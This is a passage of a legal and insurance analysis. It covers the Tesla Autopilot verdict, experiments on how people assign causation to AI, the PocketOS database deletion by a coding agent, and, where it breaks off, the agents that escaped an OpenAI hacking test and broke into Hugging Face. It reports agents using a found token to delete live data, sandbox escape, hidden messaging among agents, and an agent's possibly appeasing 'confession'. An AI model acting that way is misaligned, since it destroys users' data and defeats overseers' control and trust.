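The jurors valued the whole loss at $129 million, $20 million more than the plaintiffs had requested. The judgment then made Tesla pay only its own share of that sum, an arrangement called several liability:

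| Claimant | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.00 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.00 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129.00 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

McGee did not owe the $86.43 million under the judgment, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant. Unless that settlement was very large, compensatory damages alone would have left the victims to bear most of their loss.

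The punitive damages more than covered this gap. The jurors awarded $200 million against Tesla alone, with no reduction for McGee's 67% share of the fault. To do so, they had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The judge also told them to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger and its financial resources. The total came to $242.57 million, about four times the $60 million for which the plaintiffs had offered to settle, according to Fortune (2025).

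Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have recovered the whole $129 million from Tesla, probably less whatever McGee had paid them. Tesla's bill for compensatory damages would have roughly tripled, although the jury's view of its fault would have been the same. (The European Union's product liability directive also uses joint and several liability, as a later section explains.)

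The two sides also disagree about how the percentages affect punitive damages. A Florida statute limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla calculates the limit from its own $42.57 million share. It argues that otherwise a defendant 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the parties had also made a pre-trial agreement about the limit, and that the plaintiffs said the limit was based on all the compensatory damages. That would make the limit $387 million, three times $129 million, and the award falls within it. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to its share of the compensation.

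| Rule | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment | $42.57 million | $200.00 million | $242.57 million |
| Tesla's reading of the Florida limit | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Tesla's reading of the Constitution | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Joint and several liability, before any deduction for McGee's settlement | $129.00 million | $200.00 million | $329.00 million |

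Under Tesla's reading of Florida's limit on punitive damages, the company would owe up to $5.16 million for each percentage point of fault assigned to it: $1.29 million in compensation and up to $3.87 million in punitive damages.

### What the percentages measure

The percentages measure comparative fault, not physical contribution. If the plaintiffs' account is right, either McGee watching the road or a sound design would have prevented the crash, so his inattention and the design flaw were both but-for causes. A but-for cause is either necessary or not, so the jurors could not divide responsibility by how necessary each cause was. They instead had to judge how much of the blame each party deserved.

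No formula could have produced the jury's 67–33 split. McGee was negligent, but strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful its maker was. The jurors therefore had to compare a driver's carelessness with a car's defect, which have no common unit. The next section covers experiments on how lay people judge causation, which offer some evidence about what might influence such judgments.

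Tesla argued that McGee's share should have been 100%, or at least much closer to it. But a judge can order a new trial over the split only if the percentages are against the "manifest weight" of the evidence. That standard gives jurors a lot of discretion, so a judge might also have upheld a split of 80 to 20.

The verdict also gives engineers little guidance. The jurors heard several theories of what was wrong with the car and its warnings, and Tesla pointed out that the verdict did not show which they had accepted. So it is unclear whether they thought Tesla should have blocked unsuitable roads, monitored drivers better or added an alarm.

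The effect of a fault percentage also depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, but the victims in this case were bystanders. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla.

### The dispute over the car's data

Both sides drew evidence from the car's records. Tesla counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described a visual alert 66 seconds before the crash and no others until one appeared when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. The two accounts are consistent only if most of Tesla's warnings came at the very start of the 75 seconds.

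The plaintiffs also had a video marked with the objects that the car's software had detected. In a Bloomberg podcast, which Tesla attached to its motion, Cummings said that data had been deleted and that the plaintiffs' digital forensics specialist had recovered it. She accused Tesla of a cover-up. Tesla denied this, saying the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was never deleted or corrupted. It also said that Bloom had found neither bad faith nor harm to the plaintiffs' case.

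Without this data, the plaintiffs would have struggled to prove that the car had detected the Tahoe, and their argument about the alarm would have been much weaker. The dispute may also have affected the damages. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Cummings said afterwards that she thought the jurors had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. She was a witness, not a juror, so her opinion is weak evidence of their reasons. If she was right, part of the $200 million was punishment for conduct after the crash, which could not have caused it.

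### The appeal and later cases

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

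The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the division of fault. In its motion, Tesla cites a 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases materially identical. If an appeal eliminated only the punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.57 million, less than the plaintiffs' settlement offer.

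Tesla has since settled another suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported that a federal appeals court had undone a class action accusing the company of misleading buyers about its cars' self-driving abilities.

Tesla may have a stronger argument that the driver alone was responsible for a crash in Texas, where a Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had pressed his accelerator by no more than 20%, which left Autopilot engaged.

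## Experiments on how people divide causation between users, AI systems and developers

The Miami jurors had no formula for their 67–33 split, so they had to rely partly on their own sense of who had caused the crash. Psychologists study that sense by giving people a short story in which several parties contribute to a harm and asking how much each party caused it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such experiments about an AI system that hacks a bank.

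The answers matter to lawyers because jurors use common sense to fill gaps in the legal tests for causation. A judge can tell jurors to ask whether a loss was foreseeable, or whether a party contributed substantially to it, but no instruction fixes how foreseeable or how substantial is enough. Carro and Lagnado share Hart and Honoré's view that legal causation often rests on common-sense judgments. The sceptics' objection that courts are really making policy is weaker for jurors, who don't have to give reasons for the percentages they assign.

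### A harmless request and a criminal method

In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a popular AI system, who asked it to "generate money quickly". He did not mention banks or crime. The AI weighed several options, chose hacking and broke into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on four questions: how much each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved, how far each could foresee the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without that party. The fourth question is a graded version of the but-for test, and a low score means the party made a large difference. The two parties' ratings did not have to add up to 100, unlike a jury's percentages.

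Participants rated the AI higher than Brown on causation (80.4 against 42.2), blame (78.4 against 45) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1). They put the likelihood of the hack at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Brown. They therefore thought that both had made a difference, but saw the AI as the main cause.

### Who chose the hacking

The second study compared three versions of the story, each given to a separate group of just over 50 people. In the first, the misuse version, Brown told the AI to get money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. The second reused the harmless request. In the third, Brown told the AI that he needed funds for a political campaign but didn't ask it to do anything. The AI decided by itself that money would increase its own influence, then hacked the bank to get it. The ratings below are rounded, with the AI's first and Brown's second.

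| What Brown did | Causation | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood of the hack without the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 | 22 / 24 |
| Asked for money | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 | 19 / 41 |
| Only described his plans | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 | 29 / 48 |

When Brown ordered the crime, the ranking reversed and participants rated him as the main cause, even though the AI still did all the hacking. Whether the AI chose only the method or also the goal made no significant difference. Brown's causation rating barely fell when he asked for nothing, which is hard to defend because a man who mentions his plans to a chatbot has done much less than one who sends it to make money.

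### Swapping the user and the AI

The third study, with 160 people, reversed the roles: the AI told Brown to hack the bank, and he did it without help. Participants rated Brown at 84.4 on causation and the AI at 56.3, close to the scores when Brown gave the order (82 for him, 62.2 for the AI). When both took part in a planned crime, people saw the human as the main cause, whether he gave the order or carried it out.

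When the AI asked only for money and Brown thought of hacking himself, people rated his causation at 92.7 and the AI's at 27.4. They gave 79.5 to an AI that made the same choice as Brown, and 50.9 to a human who made the same vague request as the AI. So people assigned most of the causation to whoever chose the crime, but in either role they assigned more to a human than to an AI.

### Adding the developer

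The fourth study, also with 160 people, added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where he asked only for money, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown left the AI unsupervised while he went to buy groceries.

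| Version | Question | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hacking | Causation | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| | Likelihood of the hack without the party | 58.8 | 23.8 | 28.7 |
| Brown asked for money | Causation | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| | Likelihood of the hack without the party | 57.4 | 18.7 | 27.5 |

In each version, the developer's causation score did not differ significantly from the higher of the other two parties' scores, even though the developer did nothing on the day of the hack. In the misuse version, participants also rated the developer as better able to foresee the outcome (80.8) than the criminal who ordered the hack (71.3). They may have been thinking of a general danger, since the developer could not have known about Brown or this bank.

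The likelihood scores show that people were not simply applying the but-for test. In the misuse version, they thought the hack would probably have happened without Brown, perhaps because somebody else would have used the same AI, but they still gave him the highest causation score. They gave the AI the lowest causation score, even though they thought its absence would have made the largest difference. An investigator who asks witnesses or staff "what caused this?" may therefore get very different answers from one who asks "what would have prevented it?"

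Carro and Lagnado also conclude that the developer's presence reduced the causation people assigned to the user but not to the AI. They compare Brown's score of 38.1 with the developer present to his 50.9 in the second study. That comparison is shaky because the second study's story mentioned Brown's political ambitions and the story with the developer did not. The first study's story also left out his ambitions, and Brown scored 42.2 in it, only about four points higher than with the developer present.

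### Splitting the AI in two

Many agents combine a language model, which interprets requests and plans the steps, with software tools that carry them out (the agentic component). The fifth study, with another 160 people, described the AI as having these two parts. When Brown ordered the hacking, he scored 88.7, the language model 51.8 and the agentic component 56.7. The difference between the two parts of the AI was not significant. When he asked only for money, he scored 25, the language model 68.7 and the agentic component 78.4.

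Brown's score of 25 is far below his 42.2 in the first study and 50.9 in the second, though he made the same request each time. The reported fall in the AI's score, from 79.5 to 68.7, is smaller when both of its components are counted, because 68.7 is the language model's score alone and the two average 73.5. If the drop in Brown's score is confirmed, the way an incident report describes a system could affect how readers judge the people involved. For example, a diagram with eight software components might make the user look like a minor contributor.

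### Which explanation fits

In the simplest explanation from earlier research, people select causes by closeness to the outcome, so the last party to act seems to be the cause. This explains why the agentic component outscored the language model that directed it, but not why Brown outscored the AI after ordering the hack or why the developer scored so high. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades into Harm* (2026) reports further evidence against this explanation from four experiments with 1,777 people, who traced chains of human actions back to the person who started them and blamed that person for the harm at the end.

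Another explanation is that people pick whoever broke a norm as the cause. This fits the harmless request, where only the AI did anything wrong. It also best explains the developer's scores, since the developer neither intended the hack nor took part in it. But when Brown ordered the crime, he and the AI both broke the law, so norm-breaking alone doesn't predict which of them would score higher.

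Intention helps explain that case only if people think the AI's intention counts for less. Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy is the reason. People may see an AI that follows an order as a tool under its user's control, whereas a human could refuse the same order, so carrying it out suggests that he shares the aim. This would explain why the human scored higher in both roles.

Autonomy does not easily explain why the AI's score did not rise when it chose its own goal. People may care whether the AI chose the harmful act and pay little attention to any further freedom it had. The experiments also did not measure how much control participants thought each party had. The second study changed several things at once, because the story called Brown "malicious" only when he ordered the crime. Some of his extra 31 points on causation may come from his bad motive or from that word.

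On balance, the results suggest that people look first for whoever freely chose the harmful act, then add parties whose carelessness made it possible. Closeness to the outcome seems to matter mainly between parties of the same kind, such as two pieces of software. This pattern partly matches Hart and Honoré's rule that a free and informed human action breaks the causal chain. Participants treated an AI's choice of a criminal method as a partial break, so they assigned the user less causation but still some.

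### Other experiments

Earlier work on AI and blame gave mixed results. In a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, almost 5,000 participants considered crashes in which a human and a car shared the driving and both made mistakes. They blamed the human more than the car, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. A year later, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. Studies of robots disagree in a similar way. In one 2015 experiment, people blamed a robot more than a human for declining to sacrifice one person to save several.

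In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024), people blamed the driver of an ordinary car more than the user of an autonomous one, and the same was true of soldiers and military robots. As the human became less involved, people shifted blame to other parties. Brown's scores changed in the same direction when the AI chose the method.

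*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) is the closest medical comparison. In the study, 298 people judged a case in which a patient harmed herself a few hours after talking to either an AI or a human therapist. They rated the AI and human therapists about equally on causation and blame. But they rated an uncaring human therapist as much more of a cause than the person who had trained him, while they gave the AI therapist and its developer similar scores. As in the bank story, people traced the cause beyond the AI to its developer.

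*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found less difference between humans and machines. In three studies covering driving, medicine and the military, 628 people assigned blame according to who broke a norm, whether human or machine. The human and the machine acted independently in these stories, whereas Brown and the AI were part of a single causal chain. That may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because participants rated a human who chose to hack the bank 13 points higher on causation than an AI that made the same choice.

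### From online ratings to a jury

These experiments differ from a courtroom trial. Carro and Lagnado used a single fictional crime, and their participants were British and American users of a recruitment website who answered alone. Jurors deliberate together, which might correct or strengthen a first impression.

The stories also presented as settled every fact that the two sides would dispute at trial. Participants read that "investigations confirmed" the hack and that the AI "took the initiative". A developer's lawyer would object to the second phrase and might argue that the software had only pursued the goal its user gave it. In the Miami case, the two sides could not agree on how many warnings the car had given. The experiments therefore show what people conclude once the facts are agreed, but much of the work in a real case is establishing those facts.

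Participants received no legal instructions either. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, by contrast, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 American mock jurors that legal fault requires a lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeable harm. Each juror read two of four stories and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.

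Only 36% of these jurors gave the AI any fault in either of their stories, and about three-quarters of the individual verdicts gave it none. This suggests that the AI's very high causation scores in the bank story would not lead to similarly high shares of fault in a verdict. The comparison is imperfect because the jurors were dividing fault, not rating causation, and none of their stories had an AI that decided to commit a crime. The jurors were more willing to blame an AI that had clearly done something harmful. In one story, a restaurant owner gave an AI the password to a server and asked it to fix his slow website, and the AI deleted a neighbour's business records to free up space. Of the verdicts on that story, 37% gave the AI some fault.

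Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which an AI acts so independently that no human can fairly answer for the harm. Carro and Lagnado think the results of their bank experiments count against this, since participants held the developer causally responsible even when the AI chose the crime. But the developer in those experiments had always done something wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote two stories in which the deployer had not contributed to the harm, and in the group of jurors who judged both, 88% of verdicts gave the deployer no fault. People don't seem to blame a company just because its AI was involved, so there could still be a responsibility gap when the developer has been careful.

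### Blaming a party that cannot pay

Even if people see an AI as the main cause of a loss, a court can't order it to pay, because it has no money or insurance and isn't a legal person. A later section covers California's bar on defendants blaming the AI. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that blaming the visible system can protect the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it. They want investigators to treat such blame as a clue to what went wrong instead of dismissing it.

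Nguyen and colleagues then told their jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Part of this shift would occur even if jurors only dropped the AI and scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the victim or user still received extra fault in 27% of cases.

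One juror's answers show how excluding the AI from the division of fault can affect compensation. The juror considered a story in which an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for other users, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. The juror first gave the author 10% of the fault, the deployer 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, the juror gave the author 25%, the deployer 30% and the editor 45%. Another juror started from the same figures but moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer.

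If the editor has no money and each party owes only its own share, the author recovers $30,000 under the first juror's verdict and $55,000 under the second's. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. The author could then collect the editor's share from the deployer, who would owe $75,000 under the first verdict and $90,000 under the second. The remaining $15,000 difference arises because the first juror shifted fault from the AI to the author, and the author could not recover that amount even under joint and several liability.

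## The PocketOS deletion: an insurance loss with no attacker

The mock jurors' story about deleted business records resembles a real case. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. PocketOS had chosen the agent, which used a valid credential. Insurers find such a loss hard to classify because most cyber policies are written for breaches of security.

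### How the agent deleted the database

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where engineers test changes before customers use them. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

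To do this, the agent needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting data. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the volume that held the live database was gone.

The backups that Railway kept in the same volume seemed to be gone too, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

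When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents sometimes write whatever will appease the user. Also, the main rule the agent quoted was about Git, a program for tracking changes to code, so it did not literally cover a command to a hosting company.

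### What each contributor could have prevented

| Contributor | Part in the loss | Possible prevention |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's instruction | Set a routine task without mentioning deletion | An order to stop and ask if a credential failed |
| Claude, the model | Guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | A check of what the volume held |
| Cursor, the coding tool | Relied on written rules that did not stop the command | A block on such commands until a person approved them |
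| PocketOS's file storage | Left the token where the agent could read it | Storage out of the agent's reach |
| The token | Gave access to the whole Railway account | A token with narrower permissions |
| Railway's deletion command | Took effect at once, with no confirmation | A delay or a confirmation step |
| Railway's backup design | Deleted the ordinary backups along with the volume | Separate backups that customers could restore themselves |

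Most of these were probably but-for causes of the deletion. The instruction may not have been, since an agent that ignored other rules might also have ignored an order to stop. The backup design affected only how long the outage lasted.

Commentators picked different causes from this list. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), names the agent's "autonomous decision". Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's responsibility for later. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, criticised PocketOS for storing the token in its code. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, though he acknowledged that the old deletion command lacked the delay Railway used elsewhere. ABC News published his statement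 in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

### Where the accounts conflict

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Railway disagreed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He admitted that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Those limits control where a token works, but Crane had also complained that nothing limited what it could do. If PocketOS needed the token for its live website, one limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

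The two sides also differed about the backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the old command had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered all the data. Crane confirmed on the Sunday that Cooper had got it restored within 30 minutes, "the moment he found out". But in his original post, Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply from Cooper.

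That discrepancy matters for any claim over the outage. If Railway needed only half an hour to restore the data, most of the disruption came from the delay in reaching someone who knew how to restore it. Railway has since delayed the command by 48 hours, during which customers can undo a deletion.

### Three policies that might pay

Crane's post does not mention insurance, so suppose that PocketOS had separate policies for cyber losses, technology errors and general liability.

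Lost income from an outage is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, so the cyber policy is the obvious place to start. But most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as an attack on a server or unauthorised access by an employee who steals data, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer could argue that no such event occurred, because PocketOS had installed Cursor, the token was genuine, and Railway's system handled the command as it would have handled an engineer's.

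PocketOS could reply that having a working token is different from having permission to use it. The company had created the token for another purpose, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. An employee who steals data often has a working password too, and insurers still call that access unauthorised. The comparison is imperfect because the thief works against the employer, whereas the agent was trying to finish the employer's task. The outcome would depend on how the policy defined unauthorised access. If the policy also covered accidental system failures, PocketOS could avoid the argument.

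A technology errors and omissions policy covers a company's liability for failures in its products or services. It would not pay for PocketOS's own lost income, but it could pay if the rental businesses sued over their losses that Saturday. PocketOS could not easily defend itself by blaming the agent. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) notes that early rulings on AI errors have tended to go against deployers. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada liable for a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. Of the three policies, this one fits the customers' claims best, unless it contains an AI exclusion.

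A general liability policy covers claims by other people for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel. The rental businesses lost bookings, and nobody was hurt. PocketOS would struggle to show that missing reservations were property damage unless its policy expressly treated corrupted data as physical loss, as Merck's property policies did. Without such wording, the policy would probably pay nothing, with or without an AI exclusion.

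### The exclusion in CG 40 47

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest is an endorsement, or policy amendment, called CG 40 47, which excludes all three kinds of injury "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence (text reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and completed work.

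CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text and code. A British underwriter told Insurance Insider that the American endorsements deal with chatbots and generative AI but do not effectively cover agents. That criticism seems weak for an agent like Cursor, because the model behind it generates text and code, including the command that deleted the volume. The criticism could matter for an agent that uses another kind of model to control a machine.

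The endorsement does not specify whose AI it means, so a company that never uses AI could lose cover because its supplier did. It also has no anti-concurrent-causation clause like the one in Merck's policies. Even so, Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, warns that the exclusion may apply when AI is only one contributing factor. How broadly the exclusion applies depends mainly on how courts read "arising out of".

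### "Arising out of" and "caused by"

In *Burlington Ins. Co. v NYC Tr. Auth* (2017), New York's highest court interpreted a policy that covered injury "caused, in whole or in part" by a company's acts or omissions. Judge Rivera held that this meant injury the company had proximately caused. The law firm Saiber's *Insurance Coverage Alert* (2017) explains that the court contrasted this with the broader but-for causation associated with "arising out of".

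Florida's Supreme Court applied the broader phrase to an exclusion in *Taurus Holdings, Inc. v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty Company* (2005). Several cities had sued a gun manufacturer to recover the cost of treating victims of gun violence. The manufacturer's insurance excluded injury arising out of its products. The court held that the exclusion applied, even though other people had fired the guns. The connection must be more than coincidence but need not amount to proximate cause. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, repeated in August that in Florida the phrase has this broad meaning "even when used in a policy exclusion".

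Suppose PocketOS's cyber policy covers accidental outages but excludes losses "arising out of" AI. The agent's command was a but-for cause of the whole outage, so under the Florida approach PocketOS would recover nothing. If the exclusion instead said "caused by" AI, the insurer would have to show that the agent was a proximate cause. It could probably do so for the first hours, since the agent's command took the database offline. For the rest of the 30 hours, PocketOS could reasonably argue that the proximate cause was Railway's slowness in finding backups it already had, so the change of wording could be worth most of the claim.

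The difference grows as the injury gets further from the AI. Imagine that a tool rental business uses PocketOS's software, and that the deletion erases a note about a saw with a faulty guard. An employee rents out the saw without inspecting it, and the customer loses a finger and sues PocketOS. PocketOS's general liability policy would ordinarily cover the claim because it is for bodily injury. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer could trace the injury back through the missing note to the agent and refuse to pay. If the exclusion said "caused by", PocketOS could argue that the careless employee was the proximate cause. The tool business might also face the "arising out of" exclusion in its own policy, even if it had never used AI.

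Other states may not follow Florida. PropertyCasualty360's *"Arising out of" Means What?* (2015) reports that a federal appeals court called the phrase "very broad and vague" in 1967, and that an Illinois court agreed in 1984. In 1995 another Illinois court found it unambiguous. Ambiguous wording usually favours policyholders. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide for policyholders, advises negotiating the phrase out of policies and asking for an exception for incidental use of AI.

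### Silent AI cover

Before 2026, most policies did not mention AI. Insurers call cover under such a policy "silent AI", a term adapted from "silent cyber", the kind of cover that became an issue after NotPetya. If the saw injury had happened under a general liability policy without CG 40 47, the insurer would have had to treat it like any other injury.

Silent cover can help a policyholder, but neither side knows its extent until somebody makes a claim. The insurer has not charged for the risk, and the policyholder may find that several policies each omit part of it. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that the outcome can depend on how a claimant describes the loss. The same deletion could be a software failure under one policy and a security incident under another. The law firm also warns that insurers can remove silent cover by changing definitions elsewhere in the policy, without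 adding a conspicuous exclusion.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people separately marked each combination as expressly covered, silent, excluded or not addressed. The paper concludes that the market as a whole is sorting AI risk by type of peril rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. Munich Re emphasises cover for models whose performance declines, Armilla for AI systems that produce false information, and Coalition for deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Older kinds of policy still provide silent cover where AI was the instrument of a loss but not its legal cause.

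Leung and colleagues relied mainly on public material, including insurers' marketing. They counted a product page that promised cover for AI errors as express cover, even though the contract might be narrower. They therefore treat their count of covered risks as an upper limit. Their evidence is better for showing which risks insurers want to be known for covering than for predicting whether an insurer would pay PocketOS.

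### How insurers responded in 2026

Cyber insurers mostly chose to clarify their cover. Claims Journal reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing or adapting their policies after AI developers disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies, in one case breaking into Hugging Face. QBE said its cyber policies would still cover losses from a conventional cyber incident caused by an AI-related event. Beazley said it was developing new cover. QBE's assurance would not settle a claim like PocketOS's, because the dispute would be about whether a conventional cyber incident had happened. If an agent was working as designed when it made a costly decision, some insurers may classify that as a non-cyber event.

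Other cyber insurers cover AI explicitly, but often with limits. AXA XL added cover for some generative AI risks but excluded those from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it available for an AI claim.

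Liability insurers moved towards exclusions, with AIG and WR Berkley both filing them with American regulators. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to policies covering directors' liability, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. It removes cover for claims "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, and its definition of AI includes systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. If PocketOS's technology errors policy contained this exclusion, the insurer would have strong grounds to refuse to cover the rental businesses' claims.

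The evidence on how many insurers use these exclusions is mixed. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reported that commercial insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing" them. But in June, sources told Insurance Insider that they did not often see the exclusions in American policies. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't require it to, and competition for customers discourages insurers from offering less cover. No court had tested the new wording by July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

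### Whether insurers can separate AI from the rest of a business

Critics doubt that an exclusion can separate AI from ordinary business. Tristan Fletcher, who runs the technology company ChAI, told Insurance Insider that AI is so embedded that excluding it will often be a problem. A cyberattack is usually a distinct event, but when a company uses AI to write its software, answer customers and choose staff, the results are part of the company's own conduct. If agents write most of a software company's code, an exclusion for everything "arising out of" AI could remove coverage for almost any product failure.

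Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions at Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". This is a reasonable defence of having exclusions available while insurers have few past claims to price from, but it does not answer Fletcher's objection, which is about where an exclusion should stop. An insurer worried about one model's failure causing thousands of claims at once could exclude that event specifically, as some cyber insurers already do. CG 40 47 would also remove cover for the customer injured by the saw, a single claim that a liability insurer knows how to price.

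## The Hugging Face break-in: tracing causes among about 700 agents

PocketOS lost its database because one agent sent one command. In July 2026, about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was misaligned behaviour rather than misuse.

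Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The other account is OpenAI's own technical report. Together they contain far more detail than the courts had about NotPetya, but it is still hard to say how much any single agent contributed.

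### From a message board to a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a target program with a known flaw. To pass, the agent must use the flaw to break into the program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store that many of them shared.

Agents had been misusing this store for two months. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents were using the store to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed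 the store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests and begins launching tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and leave one another messages. One agent starts the main message board that evening |
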